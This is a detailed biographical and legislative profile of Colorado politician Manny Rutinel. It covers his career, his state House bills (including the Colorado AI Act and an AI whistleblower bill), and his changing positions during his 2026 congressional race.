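# Manny Rutinel: career, legislative record and election to Congress

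## Education, early work and entry into the Colorado House

Manny Rutinel is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who will represent Colorado's 8th Congressional District in the US House of Representatives from January 3, 2027. He won the seat in November 2026 from the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. He had represented District 32 in the Colorado House of Representatives for almost three years before resigning on September 4, 2026, to concentrate on the congressional race.

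Rutinel came to politics from economics and environmental law. In his twenties he worked for the US Army Corps of Engineers, studied law at Yale, took a job at the environmental law group Earthjustice and started Climate Refarm, a venture that aimed to pay kitchens and farms to move away from animal products. Many of the published accounts of these years are short biographies that share whole sentences, including the University of Colorado Boulder's speaker page, *Manny Rutinel*, and the Animal Law Conference's page of the same name. Rutinel or his staff probably supplied the text, so a second page that agrees with the first adds little evidence.

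### Education and the Army Corps of Engineers

Rutinel was born in Los Angeles, lived in the Dominican Republic until he was six, and then grew up in California and Florida, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Most public details about his student years come from him. He told the newspaper that he began selling blood plasma in high school, when a bank was about to foreclose on his family's house, and that he also worked at McDonald's and as a tutor. He took community college courses to finish a degree faster, and he slept on friends' couches and floors during his first semester at the University of Florida. BOLD PAC's *Manny Rutinel*, a supporter's biography, adds that he paid tuition by working as a substitute teacher. His congressional campaign regularly used these stories, and the groups backing him repeated them.

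Rutinel earned a two-year associate degree from Pasco-Hernando State College, a community college in Florida, soon after high school. He then earned two bachelor's degrees from the University of Florida, one in economics and one in microbiology, though the Colorado House Democrats' *Manny Rutinel* mentions only the microbiology degree. Ballotpedia's *Manny Rutinel* dates his bachelor's degree to 2016, his master's in applied economics from Johns Hopkins University to 2018 and his law degree from Yale to 2022.

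From 2016 to 2018 he was an economist in the Buffalo District of the Army Corps of Engineers, in upstate New York. The Corps is the federal agency that builds and maintains much of the country's water infrastructure and helps restore public works after disasters. He finished the Johns Hopkins degree in 2018, so he presumably did at least part of it while employed.

His biographies also describe him as a "first responder" in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, which struck the island in September 2017. The Army, his employer, published *Army engineers provide power for critical public facilities in Puerto Rico* in January 2018 (Kozacek, 2018). The article includes a photograph of Rutinel at a pier in San Juan. According to the caption, he was coordinating maintenance for the Corps' temporary emergency power mission alongside a colleague from the Walla Walla District.

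That mission kept nearly 1,000 federal generators running at fire stations, medical centers, and water and sewage plants while the grid was down. The pier served as both warehouse and repair shop. Corps staff tracked each generator as it arrived from the mainland or the US Virgin Islands, and contract crews checked that it worked before adding it to the stock for installation. When an installed generator had a fault too complex to fix on site, crews replaced it with a working one and sent it back to the pier. After repairing a generator, they ran it under a gradually increasing artificial load to show that it could work at capacity.

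The Army documented Rutinel's deployment at the time. "First responder" is a generous description if it suggests search and rescue, because the work on record is logistics. The article recording that work appeared almost four months after the storm, although he may have arrived well before the photograph was taken.

### Yale, Colorado and Earthjustice

Rutinel first came to Colorado in 2020, while he was a law student, to work on former governor John Hickenlooper's successful campaign for the US Senate. The Colorado Sun reported the job but did not describe his role. He moved to the state permanently in 2022, just after graduating from Yale, and settled in Commerce City, an industrial suburb northeast of Denver. He said the city reminded him of the Latino, working-class places where he grew up, and he has rejected speculation that he chose it to run for Congress.

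At Yale he worked on whether carbon markets could pay farmers to stop raising animals, a question that occupied him for several years. In these markets, a company that cannot or will not cut its own emissions can buy carbon offsets, credits that pay for cuts elsewhere. *Colorado Dem Seeking Swing Seat in Ranching District*, published by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet hostile to his candidacy, traces his interest to a 2020 proposal he co-wrote at a Yale law and policy lab. A longer version appeared in the *Environmental Law Reporter* as *Reducing Animal Agriculture Emissions* (Rutinel and Quaade, 2022). It analyzed whether an offset protocol, the rulebook for who may earn credits and how to count them, could work for farms that stop raising animals. The hard part of any such protocol is the baseline, the estimate of what a farm would have emitted if nobody had paid it to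 change.

After finishing law school in 2022, Rutinel joined Earthjustice, a nonprofit that brings environmental cases. A 2023 conference biography, *Manny Rutinel*, places him in Earthjustice's Sustainable Food and Farming Program. The Washington Free Beacon credited him with helping to force the Environmental Protection Agency to tighten its rules on slaughterhouses, but did not describe his role. Run for Something, a group that backs young progressive candidates, endorsed him in 2024. Its endorsement, *Manny Rutinel*, says he challenged large corporations over air, water and land, but names no cases. He stayed at Earthjustice for less than two years, as news reports were calling him a former Earthjustice attorney by the start of October 2023.

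### Climate Refarm

Climate Refarm was his attempt to put the offset idea into practice, and accounts of it conflict on almost every point.

The plan is clear enough. A school, hospital or other food provider replaces animal products on its menu with plant-based food. Its emissions fall, and an agreed method converts the fall into a quantity of greenhouse gas. Credits for that quantity go on sale to buyers who want to offset their own emissions, and the proceeds help pay the provider for switching. The 2023 conference biography included farmers among the people it would pay. In the later version from the Regional Air Quality Council's *Manny Rutinel* only food providers remain. (The council is a Denver-area air-quality planning body on which he held a seat for the general public, with a term running to April 2026.)

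It is unclear how far the plan got. According to Stanford Law School's *Reducing GHG Emissions in the Food Industry*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond was representing Climate Refarm in developing the method for counting emissions and was helping to draft contracts for the "potential sale" of credits, which suggests the venture was still being set up. The Washington Free Beacon wrote that the organization had helped schools and hospitals move to plant-based meals and had funded the work through its own credit system, but it named no school or hospital. Neither account has a figure for meals changed, credits sold or emissions avoided, so there is no good basis for crediting Climate Refarm with a measurable result.

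The Washington Free Beacon reported that Climate Refarm signed the *Open letter to C40 Mayors* (2022), from the campaign Future Food 4 Climate. The campaign addressed the letter in October 2022 to C40, a network of mayors working on climate change, who were about to meet in Buenos Aires. It asked them to adopt plant-based food policies and complained that the summit menu featured meat and dairy. According to the Free Beacon, it also urged cities to consider taxing meat, dairy and eggs, a proposal Rutinel has since disowned.

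Sources differ on whether the organization was a company or a nonprofit. Rutinel's earlier biographies call it a company, while Sam Liccardo's *Manny Rutinel (CO-08)*, a page the California congressman published to support Rutinel's 2026 campaign, describes him as leading "a climate nonprofit." The law firm called it a "public benefit entity." That could mean a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a social purpose, or a nonprofit, since some states also use "public benefit" for a class of nonprofits. It seems more likely to have been a company with a social purpose, because the descriptions closest to the time, probably Rutinel's own, use the word "company" and because its business was to sell credits. An incorporation filing would settle the question.

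Rutinel founded Climate Refarm while at law school and had been its chief executive since 2021. The Free Beacon reported that he launched it after leaving Earthjustice, but the 2023 conference biography describes him as an Earthjustice attorney who had already founded it, and lists his job title as CEO and his organization as Earthjustice. He remained chief executive after entering the legislature, since an Animal Law Conference page marked 2024 listed him as both state representative and chief executive. Climate Refarm had dissolved by the time the Free Beacon wrote about him during his congressional campaign.

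### The vacancy committee

A vacancy committee appointed Rutinel to the Colorado House. When a Colorado legislator left a seat early, a committee of local members of the same party chose the replacement, and other voters had no say until the next general election. The Colorado Sun (2023) found that such committees had at some point appointed nearly a quarter of the lawmakers then serving.

The House District 32 seat opened after State Senator Dominick Moreno left to work for Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston. A vacancy committee chose the district's representative, Dafna Michaelson Jenet, to fill Moreno's Senate seat, and a second committee then had to fill hers. Rutinel was already running for the House seat in 2024, when term limits barred Michaelson Jenet from seeking it again. Michaelson Jenet nominated him and Moreno seconded, as Wilson (2023) reported in *Colorado Democrats pick Manny Rutinel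 to take vacant seat in Legislature*. The committee chose him over Lucy Molina, a climate activist. Before the vote, he promised to work for a safer environment and equal access to good schools.

Rutinel won the House District 32 seat by 23 votes to 5, with 29 of the committee's 34 members attending. Wilson gave the count as 23 to 6, and that figure still circulates, but the Colorado Democratic Party's *Manny Rutinel elected to House District 32* (2023) corrected it the same day because someone had misreported the result during the meeting.

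The committee selected Rutinel on October 2, 2023. The party announced the result that day, a Monday, and Wilson's report also has the committee meeting on a Monday. Ballotpedia dates the appointment to October 9, which may reflect a later formality. *Manny Rutinel hopes to make impact in statehouse* (Longo Better, 2024), an interview in the Commerce City newspaper, wrongly gives November 2023. It also says he was born in the Dominican Republic and moved to Colorado in 2021, both of which conflict with the Sun's later reporting. Ballotpedia lists him as taking office on October 13, the best available date for his swearing-in. The legislature was out of session until January, so his first working session was that of 2024.

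Rutinel first won an election in 2024, while serving out the remainder of Michaelson Jenet's term, which ran until January 2025. Sources that say he won the seat in 2022 are mistaken. The confusion is understandable, since the party's own headline described him as "elected" in 2023 and The Colorado Sun (2025) called his 2024 victory a reelection.

Rutinel ran unopposed in 2024, receiving 3,426 votes in the Democratic primary on June 25 and 22,853 in the general election on November 5. His campaign still raised $94,601 and spent nearly all of it, according to Ballotpedia. On January 27, 2025, less than three months after the general election, he announced that he would run for Congress. The Democratic primary of June 2026 was therefore the first time he had to beat another candidate on a public ballot.

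### The two districts

House District 32 covers Commerce City, Welby and nearby unincorporated parts of Adams County, along Interstate 76. Rutinel described it to Longo Better as Latino and working class, and said its residents worried most about the cost of living and pollution. The best-known polluter is the oil company Suncor, which runs a refinery in Commerce City. Suncor had just received a $10.5 million fine when Rutinel gave the interview. He welcomed it and said the state could do a lot more.

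The 8th Congressional District, which Colorado gained after the 2020 census, is far larger and much less urban than Rutinel's state House district. It runs from Denver's northern suburbs through Adams and Weld counties, up US Highway 85 to Greeley. About 40% of its residents are Latino. The district includes Commerce City, so his new constituents include those he represented in the state House.

Livestock dominates farming in the district, where 79% of the more than 2,000 farms sell livestock, poultry or related products, according to Axios' *Manny Rutinel once said veganism is a solution to food costs* (2026). The district's ranches, feedlots and dairies produced about $1.2 billion in animal products in 2022, The Colorado Sun reported, and Greeley has one of the country's largest beef slaughterhouses, owned by the meatpacker JBS. Some coverage of the race gives larger numbers, such as the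 Washington Free Beacon's roughly 4,000 farms and ranches and $2.4 billion in sales, but those are for all of Weld County, not the district.

Oil is the other big industry. Townhall, a conservative outlet, said the district produces nearly 4 percent of all American oil, but that figure may be for all of Colorado, as was the count of 300,000 jobs given alongside it.

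## Bills, committee work and votes in the Colorado House

Rutinel was a prime sponsor of 30 bills over three regular sessions, from January 2024 to May 2026, and at least 16 of them became law. A prime sponsor introduces a bill and steers it through a chamber by explaining it to committees, bargaining with opponents, moving amendments and finding the votes. Co-sponsors only add their names. A bill needs a prime sponsor in each chamber, so a House member can also lead a bill that began in the Senate.

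He was a lead sponsor of 18 bills in 2024, six in 2025 and six in 2026. Colorado Capitol Watch, a bill-tracking service, lists 13 of the 2024 bills as signed and five as dead. Ten of the 2024 bills were Senate bills that he carried in the House. At least two of the 2025 bills failed. The Colorado General Assembly's *Representative Manny Rutinel* shows that all six of his 2026 bills began in the House, so Senate bills account for most of the drop from 2024. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed at least three of the 2026 bills. Two others failed, and one on homelessness was awaiting his action in late May.

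Four of the 2024 bills also had a Republican prime sponsor, and all four became law. They dealt with living organ donors, telehealth, the sterilization of cats and dogs, and unlawful restrictions in land records. The five bills that failed were all among the 14 with only Democratic prime sponsors. This difference may reflect the bills' subjects more than the sponsors' parties, since a subject like organ donation draws little opposition.

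Rutinel sat on the Energy and Environment Committee and the State, Civic, Military and Veterans Affairs Committee. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) listed him on Energy and Environment in his first session, and the tracking site TrackBill still listed him as an ordinary member of both committees in March 2026. The only sign of a leadership post is on FastDemocracy, another tracking site, which lists him as chair of a Language Access Advisory Board, a post TrackBill does not list.

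### An air pollution bill from start to finish

House Bill 24-1338 came out of a state task force on environmental justice, which issued its final report in November 2022. The task force wanted Colorado to study the combined effect of pollution on particular communities. A permit decision based on one facility can miss the total burden on a neighborhood that has several.

Rutinel and Elizabeth Velasco, a Democrat from Glenwood Springs, introduced the bill on February 26, 2024. Its most disputed clause would have let city and county officials ask the state's Air Quality Control Commission to limit new or expanding facilities that could add to harmful emissions in their area. Each request could have lasted five years and been renewed.

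Business lawyers disliked the clause, according to The Sum & Substance, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's news site. Doug Benevento, who chaired the chamber's energy and environment council, said it amounted to a local veto over facilities that the state had permitted. He and other lawyers also doubted that Colorado could hand local governments powers that the federal Environmental Protection Agency had delegated to the state. Local governments did not want the power either, telling the sponsors that they lacked the money and expertise to document cumulative impacts.

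The House Energy and Environment Committee heard the bill on March 21. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB24-1338* (2024) lists 24 witnesses, of whom 13 supported the bill, 10 wanted changes and one, speaking for Weld County's commissioners, opposed it. Most of these 10 came from environmental and community groups that thought the bill was too weak. Rebecca Curry of Earthjustice, Rutinel's former employer, objected that it did not explicitly require state agencies to consider the new studies when making decisions.

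Rutinel made concessions to both sides. He dropped the local-limits clause. He also added amendments that let agencies consider the studies when weighing alternatives to projects that would raise emissions, and that required agencies to show how they would use the studies. The committee then passed the bill 9 to 4 on party lines. Gabe Evans, then a state representative, voted for one of the sponsors' amendments but against the bill.

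The bill passed the House Appropriations Committee 7 to 4 on April 19 and the full House 43 to 18 on April 22. Voting split entirely along party lines, with Democrats in favor, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024). The Senate passed it 20 to 13 without amendment on May 8, the last day of the session, so it did not need another House vote. Polis signed it on May 28.

The law, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Cumulative Impacts & Environmental Justice* (2024) summarizes it, has four main parts:

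- An office of environmental justice must oversee at least two detailed studies of heavily polluted communities, with outside contractors doing the analysis.
- The state's air pollution division must hire a refinery expert to examine whether Colorado should adopt refinery rules.
- Refineries must give the division real-time emissions data.
- A rapid response team must inspect sites after air quality complaints and publish what action the state took.

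Lawmakers set aside about $1.8 million for these measures. The refinery provisions in effect applied only to Suncor's plant, the only refinery operating in Colorado. The law gave Rutinel's constituents more information about Suncor and quicker inspections, but it set no new limit on the plant's emissions.

Two tougher bills he helped lead in 2024 failed. House Bill 24-1339 would have removed several of the ways large manufacturers could comply with the state's emissions rules. It died in the House Appropriations Committee. Senate Bill 24-165 would have paused preparatory work at oil and gas sites from June through August, when ozone is worst. It died in a Senate committee.

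### Corporate greenhouse gas disclosure

In 2025 Rutinel tried to make large companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions. House Bill 25-1119 covered any business operating in Colorado with revenue above $1 billion, according to BillTrack50 (2025). From 2028 each company would have reported emissions from its own operations and from the energy it bought. From 2029 it would also have reported emissions from its suppliers and from customers' use of its products, which are much harder to measure. Independent auditors would have checked the figures.

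California already had a similar law. Rutinel assured Ceres (2025), a nonprofit that promotes sustainable business, that Colorado would accept reports prepared for California. This would have spared companies some duplicate work, but it did not win over business groups.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB25-1119* (2025) shows that bankers, oil companies, retailers, hospitals and the Colorado Farm Bureau were among the bill's opponents at the hearing on February 27, 2025. The state health department, which had backed Rutinel's air pollution bill a year earlier, also opposed this one. Ten people spoke in favor, eight of them representing only themselves. The committee accepted three of Rutinel's amendments and then rejected the bill 8 to 5, with four Democrats voting against it. Rutinel sat on the committee, and Democrats held nine of its 13 seats.

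### Elections, health, animals and homelessness

Senate Bill 24-072 requires counties to offer in-person voting at their jails for inmates who are still eligible to vote, such as those awaiting trial. Rutinel led the bill in the House with Kyle Brown, and Polis signed it.

His health bills also succeeded. House Bill 24-1132, which he led with the Republican Mary Bradfield, supports living organ donors, and Colorado Capitol Watch lists it under taxes, employment and health insurance. Senate Bill 24-001 continued the state's youth mental health services program. Dafna Michaelson Jenet, whose House seat Rutinel had taken, was one of its Senate sponsors. They worked together on four of his 2024 bills, including the air pollution bill, and all four became law.

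Senate Bill 24-067, on animal test subjects in health-related research, died in the Senate's health committee. Rutinel returned to the issue in 2025 with a bill to protect test animals from euthanasia.

One of Rutinel's 2025 bills proposed a council to coordinate state agencies' work on homelessness. A year later, his House Bill 26-1202 would require the Department of Local Affairs to propose a statewide strategy to prevent and resolve homelessness. The bill reached Governor Polis on May 19, 2026. In Colorado, a bill becomes law without the governor's signature unless he vetoes it.

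### Workplace safety and gun tracing

Rutinel and Velasco proposed House Bill 26-1054 in response to cuts at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. Their original version would have let the state labor department replace any repealed federal standards with state ones at least as strict as those in force in September 2025. "By cutting OSHA, the administration is giving bad actors a green light," Rutinel told the Kiowa County Press.

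The House passed the bill 42 to 23 on May 5, 2026. On May 13, the last day of the session, the Senate defeated it 17 to 18, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2026). Six Democrats voted no. The Sum & Substance's *Legislators kill one workplace-safety bill, pass another on final day of session* attributed the defeat to doubts about when the state rules would apply. By then the bill gave the attorney general's office the power to make the rules, and employers feared having to follow conflicting state and federal rules.

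Rutinel had more success with House Bill 26-1265, on guns that police recover or confiscate. The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives runs eTrace, a system that traces a gun from its maker to its first retail buyer. The bill required every local police agency to register for eTrace, submit these guns for tracing, with some exceptions, and share the information with the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Law Enforcement National Electronic Tracing System & Share Program* (2026). Polis signed the bill on June 1, according to the Colorado House Democrats' *ICYMI* (2026).

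### Artificial intelligence

Rutinel and Brianna Titone were the House prime sponsors of Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act. Senator Robert Rodriguez led it in the Senate. The bill was introduced on April 10, 2024, and Polis signed it on May 17, according to Plural, a legislation tracker.

The act dealt with AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. Developers also had to document known risks, and businesses had to assess each system's effects, tell people when it was in use, explain adverse decisions and offer a way to appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce these duties.

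Polis signed the act with misgivings and set up a task force to revise it before its February 2026 start date. On May 5, 2025, a Senate committee killed Rodriguez's own bill to amend the act, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). In a special session that August, one committee rejected a full repeal, and another killed a bill to narrow the act and postpone it to August 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB25B-1009* (2025). Lawmakers settled for a shorter delay, to June 30, 2026.

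Lawmakers then repealed and replaced the act in 2026, after what Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* called a backlash from industry and the Trump administration. The regular session ended in mid-May, so the original duties probably never applied to any company. Rutinel was not a prime sponsor of the replacement.

His other AI bill, House Bill 25-1212, which he led with Republican Matt Soper, would have protected workers who reported dangers from the most advanced AI models. Colorado already protected workers who reported workplace hazards. The bill would have also covered reports of risks that a company's product posed to the public, even if the company had broken no law. Rutinel's examples of such risks, in Law Week Colorado's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Protect Whistleblowers at Large Artificial Intelligence Companies*, included scams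 and autonomous cyberattacks on public infrastructure.

As amended, the bill applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on training models within 12 months and at least $20 million on a single model. Perhaps ten companies worldwide met that threshold, according to The Sum & Substance's *Artificial intelligence workers may get special protections in Colorado*. As introduced, the bill required each developer to run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to any worker who used it. A worker who suffered retaliation could sue for reinstatement, punitive damages and the greater of $10,000 or lost pay.

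Business groups called those remedies punitive and wanted the task force to finish its work first. Polis's administration argued that companies would move AI jobs to other states. Soper replied that the danger to the public justified the protection, and he and Rutinel promised to keep negotiating. Some Democrats wanted the bill to cover financial harm and privacy as well.

The House Judiciary Committee passed HB 25-1212 by 7 to 3 on March 4, 2025, with members of both parties on each side. The full House repeatedly postponed debate, finally to May 9, which fell after the session ended. The bill died without a floor vote, and Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25-1212* (2025) lists it as "deemed lost" on May 8.

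### Rutinel and Bird

Shannon Bird, a Westminster Democrat, served with Rutinel until she resigned in 2026 to run against him in the congressional primary. She had led the Joint Budget Committee and was known as a moderate. The Colorado Sun judged his voting record "firmly more progressive" than hers on immigration, housing and drug policy, but its profile of the two cited no roll calls to support that.

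Rutinel and Bird voted together on many bills. Both backed his air pollution bill on the House floor, according to FastDemocracy's *Cumulative Impacts & Environmental Justice* (2024), and Bird had already voted for it in the Appropriations Committee.

Rutinel's votes on guns and housing were firmly progressive. In April 2024 he voted to ban the sale of many semiautomatic weapons (House Bill 24-1292) and to restrict carrying guns in sensitive places (Senate Bill 24-131), according to BillTrack50's voting record. The House passed the weapons ban, but its Senate sponsor had it killed because it lacked the votes to pass, according to CASB, the state association of school boards. On housing, he voted to require landlords to have a reason for evicting a tenant (House Bill 24-1098). He was also a lead sponsor of House Bill 24-1007, which stops local governments from capping how many unrelated people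 may share a home. Many moderate Democrats cast the same votes, so these votes alone do not show how far his politics were from Bird's.

The clearest split came over Senate Bill 25-276, which barred local officials from sharing personal information about immigration status with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The bill also limited where ICE agents could go inside schools, hospitals, child care centers and libraries without a judge's warrant. Velasco and Lorena Garcia, an Adams County Democrat, were the House prime sponsors, and Rutinel was a co-sponsor.

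Bird voted against the bill in the House Appropriations Committee on April 30, 2025. The Colorado Sun reported that she was the only Democrat to join the committee's four Republicans in opposing it, and the bill passed 6 to 5. Rutinel was not on the committee. The full House passed the bill 42 to 21 on May 3, and Colorado Capitol Watch's *House and Senate Votes for Bill* (2025) lists Bird as absent.

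In the 2026 primary, the super PAC Latino Victory Fund ran an ad saying that "only one Democrat voted for police cooperation with ICE" and for raids on schools and hospitals. Bird was the only Democrat to vote against new limits on ICE, but the ad omitted that this was a committee vote. It also exaggerated by presenting that vote as support for raids.

In March 2026, Rutinel helped lead an effort in which 31 lawmakers called on ICE to be open about its detention sites in Colorado. House Bill 26-1276 would let the state health department hold ICE detention centers to health and safety standards, and the House passed it on party lines, according to The Gazette's *Colorado Democrats eye new state requirements for ICE facilities* (2026). Rutinel therefore presumably voted for it, but he was not a prime sponsor.

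### The tax credit bill and his resignation

A count of sponsored bills gives equal weight to the Colorado AI Act and a bill on massage facilities, which he also led in 2026. It can also leave out work that a legislator hands to a colleague. House Bill 26-1240 would have let older workers claim the state's earned income tax credit, which supplements the income of low-paid workers, by removing its maximum age. The bill died in House Appropriations and counts as one of Rutinel's failures. Garcia told The Colorado Sun that Rutinel had agreed to fold the proposal into a tax bill of hers to help get both ideas passed, but anything her bill achieved would not count toward his total. Some colleagues told the newspaper that he did not seem to care who got the credit, although at least Garcia had endorsed him by then.

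Rutinel resigned on September 4, 2026 (Birkeland, 2026, *Colorado Rep. Manny Rutinel resigns to focus on pivotal Congressional race*), two months before the general election and four months before his term ended. The regular session had ended in May, so he missed none of its votes by resigning. María González succeeded him.

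## Public statements and changes of position

Rutinel changed several of his stated positions while running for Congress. In a July 2025 recording, he told the Working Families Party, a left-wing group that endorses candidates, that he supported single-payer health care, a fracking ban and student debt cancellation. Ten months later he gave different answers on all three. He had already moved away from years of criticizing animal farming.

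A politician who sounds different may have changed his mind, be stressing other parts of the same views, or be telling a new audience what it wants to hear. Dated statements can show that a position changed, but they show why much less reliably, because a politician can use the same words whether the change is sincere or tactical.

### The Working Families Party interview

Rutinel gave the interview about six months into his campaign, hoping for the Working Families Party's endorsement. He said voters wanted someone who "takes bold stances on policies" (The Colorado Sun, 2026). That same month the party endorsed a rival, Amie Baca-Oehlert, a former president of the state teachers' union, who later left the race (Working Families Party, 2025). The Denver Gazette's *Sparks fly in debate between Democrats in Colorado’s 8th CD primary* wrongly lists the party as one of Rutinel's endorsers.

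Deep Singh Badhesha, a liberal commentator and former friend of Rutinel, posted the recording online in early June 2026, days before county clerks began mailing primary ballots. The party itself never released it. The party's Colorado branch disavowed the leak, according to *CO-08 Dems Slug It Out After Socialist Shenanigans* (2026), a post on the political blog Colorado Pols. Rutinel's campaign responded by explaining his answers, so the recording's authenticity does not seem to be in doubt.

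The later answers come from an interview for The Colorado Sun's voter guide and from a debate on May 28, 2026.

| Issue | Recorded interview, July 2025 | Voter guide and debate, May 2026 | Campaign's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fracking | Ban it | No federal ban; "all of the above" energy | The war with Iran raised gas prices |
| Student debt | Cancel it | Relief after extended public interest work | His position never changed |
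| Health care | Single-payer | Restore federal funding and explore a public option | None for dropping single-payer |

Fracking, which uses high-pressure fluid to free oil and gas from rock, is an important issue in the oil-producing district. In the voter guide, Rutinel avoided a yes-or-no answer on fracking but said he supported a moratorium on new oil and gas leases on federal land. At the debate, he said he would not support a federal ban on fracking, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported.

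His campaign manager, Clay Volino, attributed the change to the war. Kyle Clark, the moderator of a televised debate on June 8, asked Rutinel whether he would support a ban again once the war ends, and Rutinel did not answer directly. If the war were the only reason for the change, his support should return when it ends, so the war seems more like a convenient reason than the only one.

The dispute over student debt is about how broadly Rutinel supported forgiveness. The federal government already forgives the remaining loans of people who make payments for ten years while working in public service. Volino said Rutinel had always supported that program. That may well be true, but he could have supported it and also wanted to cancel everyone else's debt. The Sun paraphrased his 2025 answer on debt without quoting it, which leaves some room for the campaign's interpretation and makes this the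 least certain of the three reversals.

Under a single-payer system, one public insurer covers everyone, while a public option is a government plan that people can choose instead of private insurance. The campaign did not explain why Rutinel had stopped calling for single-payer. Volino said that Rutinel would work with anyone to make care affordable, "whatever shape that takes," and wanted to start by reversing cuts to Medicaid and to Affordable Care Act funding.

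Clark asked Rutinel three times whether he still supported it, and Rutinel did not answer. He said in that debate that his short interview answers had not conveyed his full positions. None of the accounts of the debate reports him arguing that a public option was a first step toward single-payer, a view many Democrats hold.

The recording shows that Rutinel changed his stated positions on fracking and health care between 2025 and 2026, but not which answers he believed. He had a reason to please his audience both times. In 2025 he wanted a left-wing group's endorsement, and in 2026 he was addressing voters in a swing district.

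### Animal farming

Rutinel criticized animal farming for much longer, and in too many settings for the criticism to have been meant for a single audience. He gave up meat at 14 after watching a documentary. At the University of Florida he protested shirtless, draped in a banner from the animal rights group PETA. He also wore a sign reading "Animal liberation is human liberation," according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Colorado Dem Running for Congress as 'Friend' of Ranchers*.

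In 2017, aged 22, Rutinel wrote a series of since-deleted Reddit posts. He looked forward to an "animal liberation amendment," after which the remaining farm animals would live in sanctuaries or as pets. The Colorado Sun described this as support for a movement to give animals the same legal standing as humans and so end their slaughter for food. He also recommended vegan dog food. In other posts found by Axios, he called animal agriculture an "injustice" and suggested that meat was why people's food bills were so high.

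His later statements were more about policy. In 2021 a Yale campus publication quoted him calling animal agriculture "a horrific, exploitative industry." That year he also told a Connecticut legislative committee that the world "must dramatically shift away from animal products," citing a report on climate change. His 2022 law journal article on paying livestock farmers to grow plants raised the possibility of a federal moratorium on new or expanded large livestock farms, to keep other farms from adding animals as the paid farms gave theirs up.

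He was still speaking this way when he entered the legislature. In October 2023, days after his appointment, he told law students at the University of Denver that he had gone into politics partly because of the treatment of farm animals. He called two proposed Denver ballot measures, which would have banned fur sales and slaughterhouses in the city, "really awesome." He also said that people in the meat and oil industry were scared of him and that "maybe they should be a little scared," according to an opinion column in The Denver Gazette (2026). Barton (2026) reported in *Colorado Dem Manny Rutinel, Running in a District Where Ranching Is Central* that he had also boasted that his "entire" job at an environmental group was to sue large meat corporations "for all they're worth."

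As a candidate, Rutinel called Colorado's ranchers and farmers "the envy of the world" and said he had not been a vegan for several years. On August 26, 2026, he ate a beef taco on camera at a campaign stop in Thornton, and The Colorado Sun (2026) confirmed that he finished it.

He said conversations with ranchers and with producers at farmers markets had changed his mind. They looked after their animals, he said, and managed their water and grazing well. He could not say when his view had changed. He also attributed the Reddit posts to his youth, calling them the views of "a 22-year-old kid." That explanation applies only to the posts, since he was in his mid-twenties when he testified in Connecticut and in his late twenties when he spoke in Denver, by then as a lawyer and a newly chosen state representative.

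Rutinel asked voters to judge him by his work in the legislature, including efforts to stop foreign entities from buying farmland, expand a state farm loan program and protect Colorado-grown products from false advertising. The United Farm Workers and the union that represents workers at the JBS slaughterhouse in Greeley endorsed him. This work and these endorsements are decent evidence that he was willing to help farmers and farm workers, but little evidence of what he thinks about raising animals for food. His bills on laboratory animals in 2024 and 2025 suggest that he still cared about animal welfare after he stopped criticizing farms.

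He could plausibly have changed his mind on this issue, since he had begun to represent people who lived near ranches and had started eating meat. The change could also plausibly have been tactical, because he was running in a district that depends on livestock. His eating a taco on camera is weak evidence either way.

Youth also explains only part of Gabe Evans's record on same-sex marriage. In 2004, at 17, he wrote in a letter to a newspaper that it would have a "terrible effect" on society. He later said that he had matured and no longer wanted to ban it, but Guides.vote's *2026 Colorado (CA-08) US House Voters Guide* (2026) records him agreeing as late as 2022 that marriage is the union of one man and one woman.

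### Israel

The evidence for a reversal on Israel is weaker. Badhesha said Rutinel had called Israel's conduct in Gaza a "genocide". In the voter guide, Rutinel said he supported continued US military funding for Israel, along with de-escalation and a two-state solution. He named no conditions for the funding in his published answer, although the question included them.

Badhesha was describing private remarks, and he had fallen out with Rutinel by the time he made them public. A recording supports his claims about fracking and health care, but none supports this one. Rutinel did not deny using the word. He told The Colorado Sun that the conflict was one of the world's most complex and said, "I do not boil it down to one word descriptors." That reply is not an admission, but someone who had never used the word could easily have given a stronger one.

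### Critics and defenders

Badhesha, who had been a fiercely loyal supporter, was upset enough to ask for his campaign donations back. He thought Rutinel's shifts on Israel, fracking and health care all had the same cause. "The Manny I knew in 2022 was worth fighting for," he wrote, adding that he did not recognize the candidate of 2026. His long acquaintance with Rutinel makes his view worth considering, though his anger is a reason for some caution.

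Shannon Bird, a centrist, made a similar charge. She said in NOTUS's *Colorado Democrats Debate What Matters More* (2026) that she told every audience the same thing and that Rutinel changed his answers depending on the audience.

Republicans focused their criticism of Rutinel on meat. In *Radical Rutinel Railed Against Meat and Dairy Industries* (2026), the NRCC, the party's House campaign committee, attacked his "anti-meat and anti-dairy crusade." Others called him "Meatless Manny," and Joe Gruters, the Republican national chairman, said, "The guy is nuts." Evans argued more substantively that the animal protection policies Rutinel once supported would crush the district's farmers and ranchers.

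Some of the distrust came from outside the Republican Party. The Rocky Mountain Farmers Union, which had backed Evans's Democratic opponent in 2024, supported Bird in the 2026 primary and then Evans in the general election because of Rutinel's past statements. Travis Grant, who runs the Colorado Livestock Association, expected Rutinel to say what he needed to get elected and then return to his old agenda. Rutinel's votes in Congress will be a better test of that prediction than his campaign statements.

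Rutinel defended himself by telling NOTUS, "I've been consistent in my values," which he defined as fighting for working people. He could hold those values and still change his mind about how to help working people, and the values are broad enough to fit almost any Democratic position on health care or energy.

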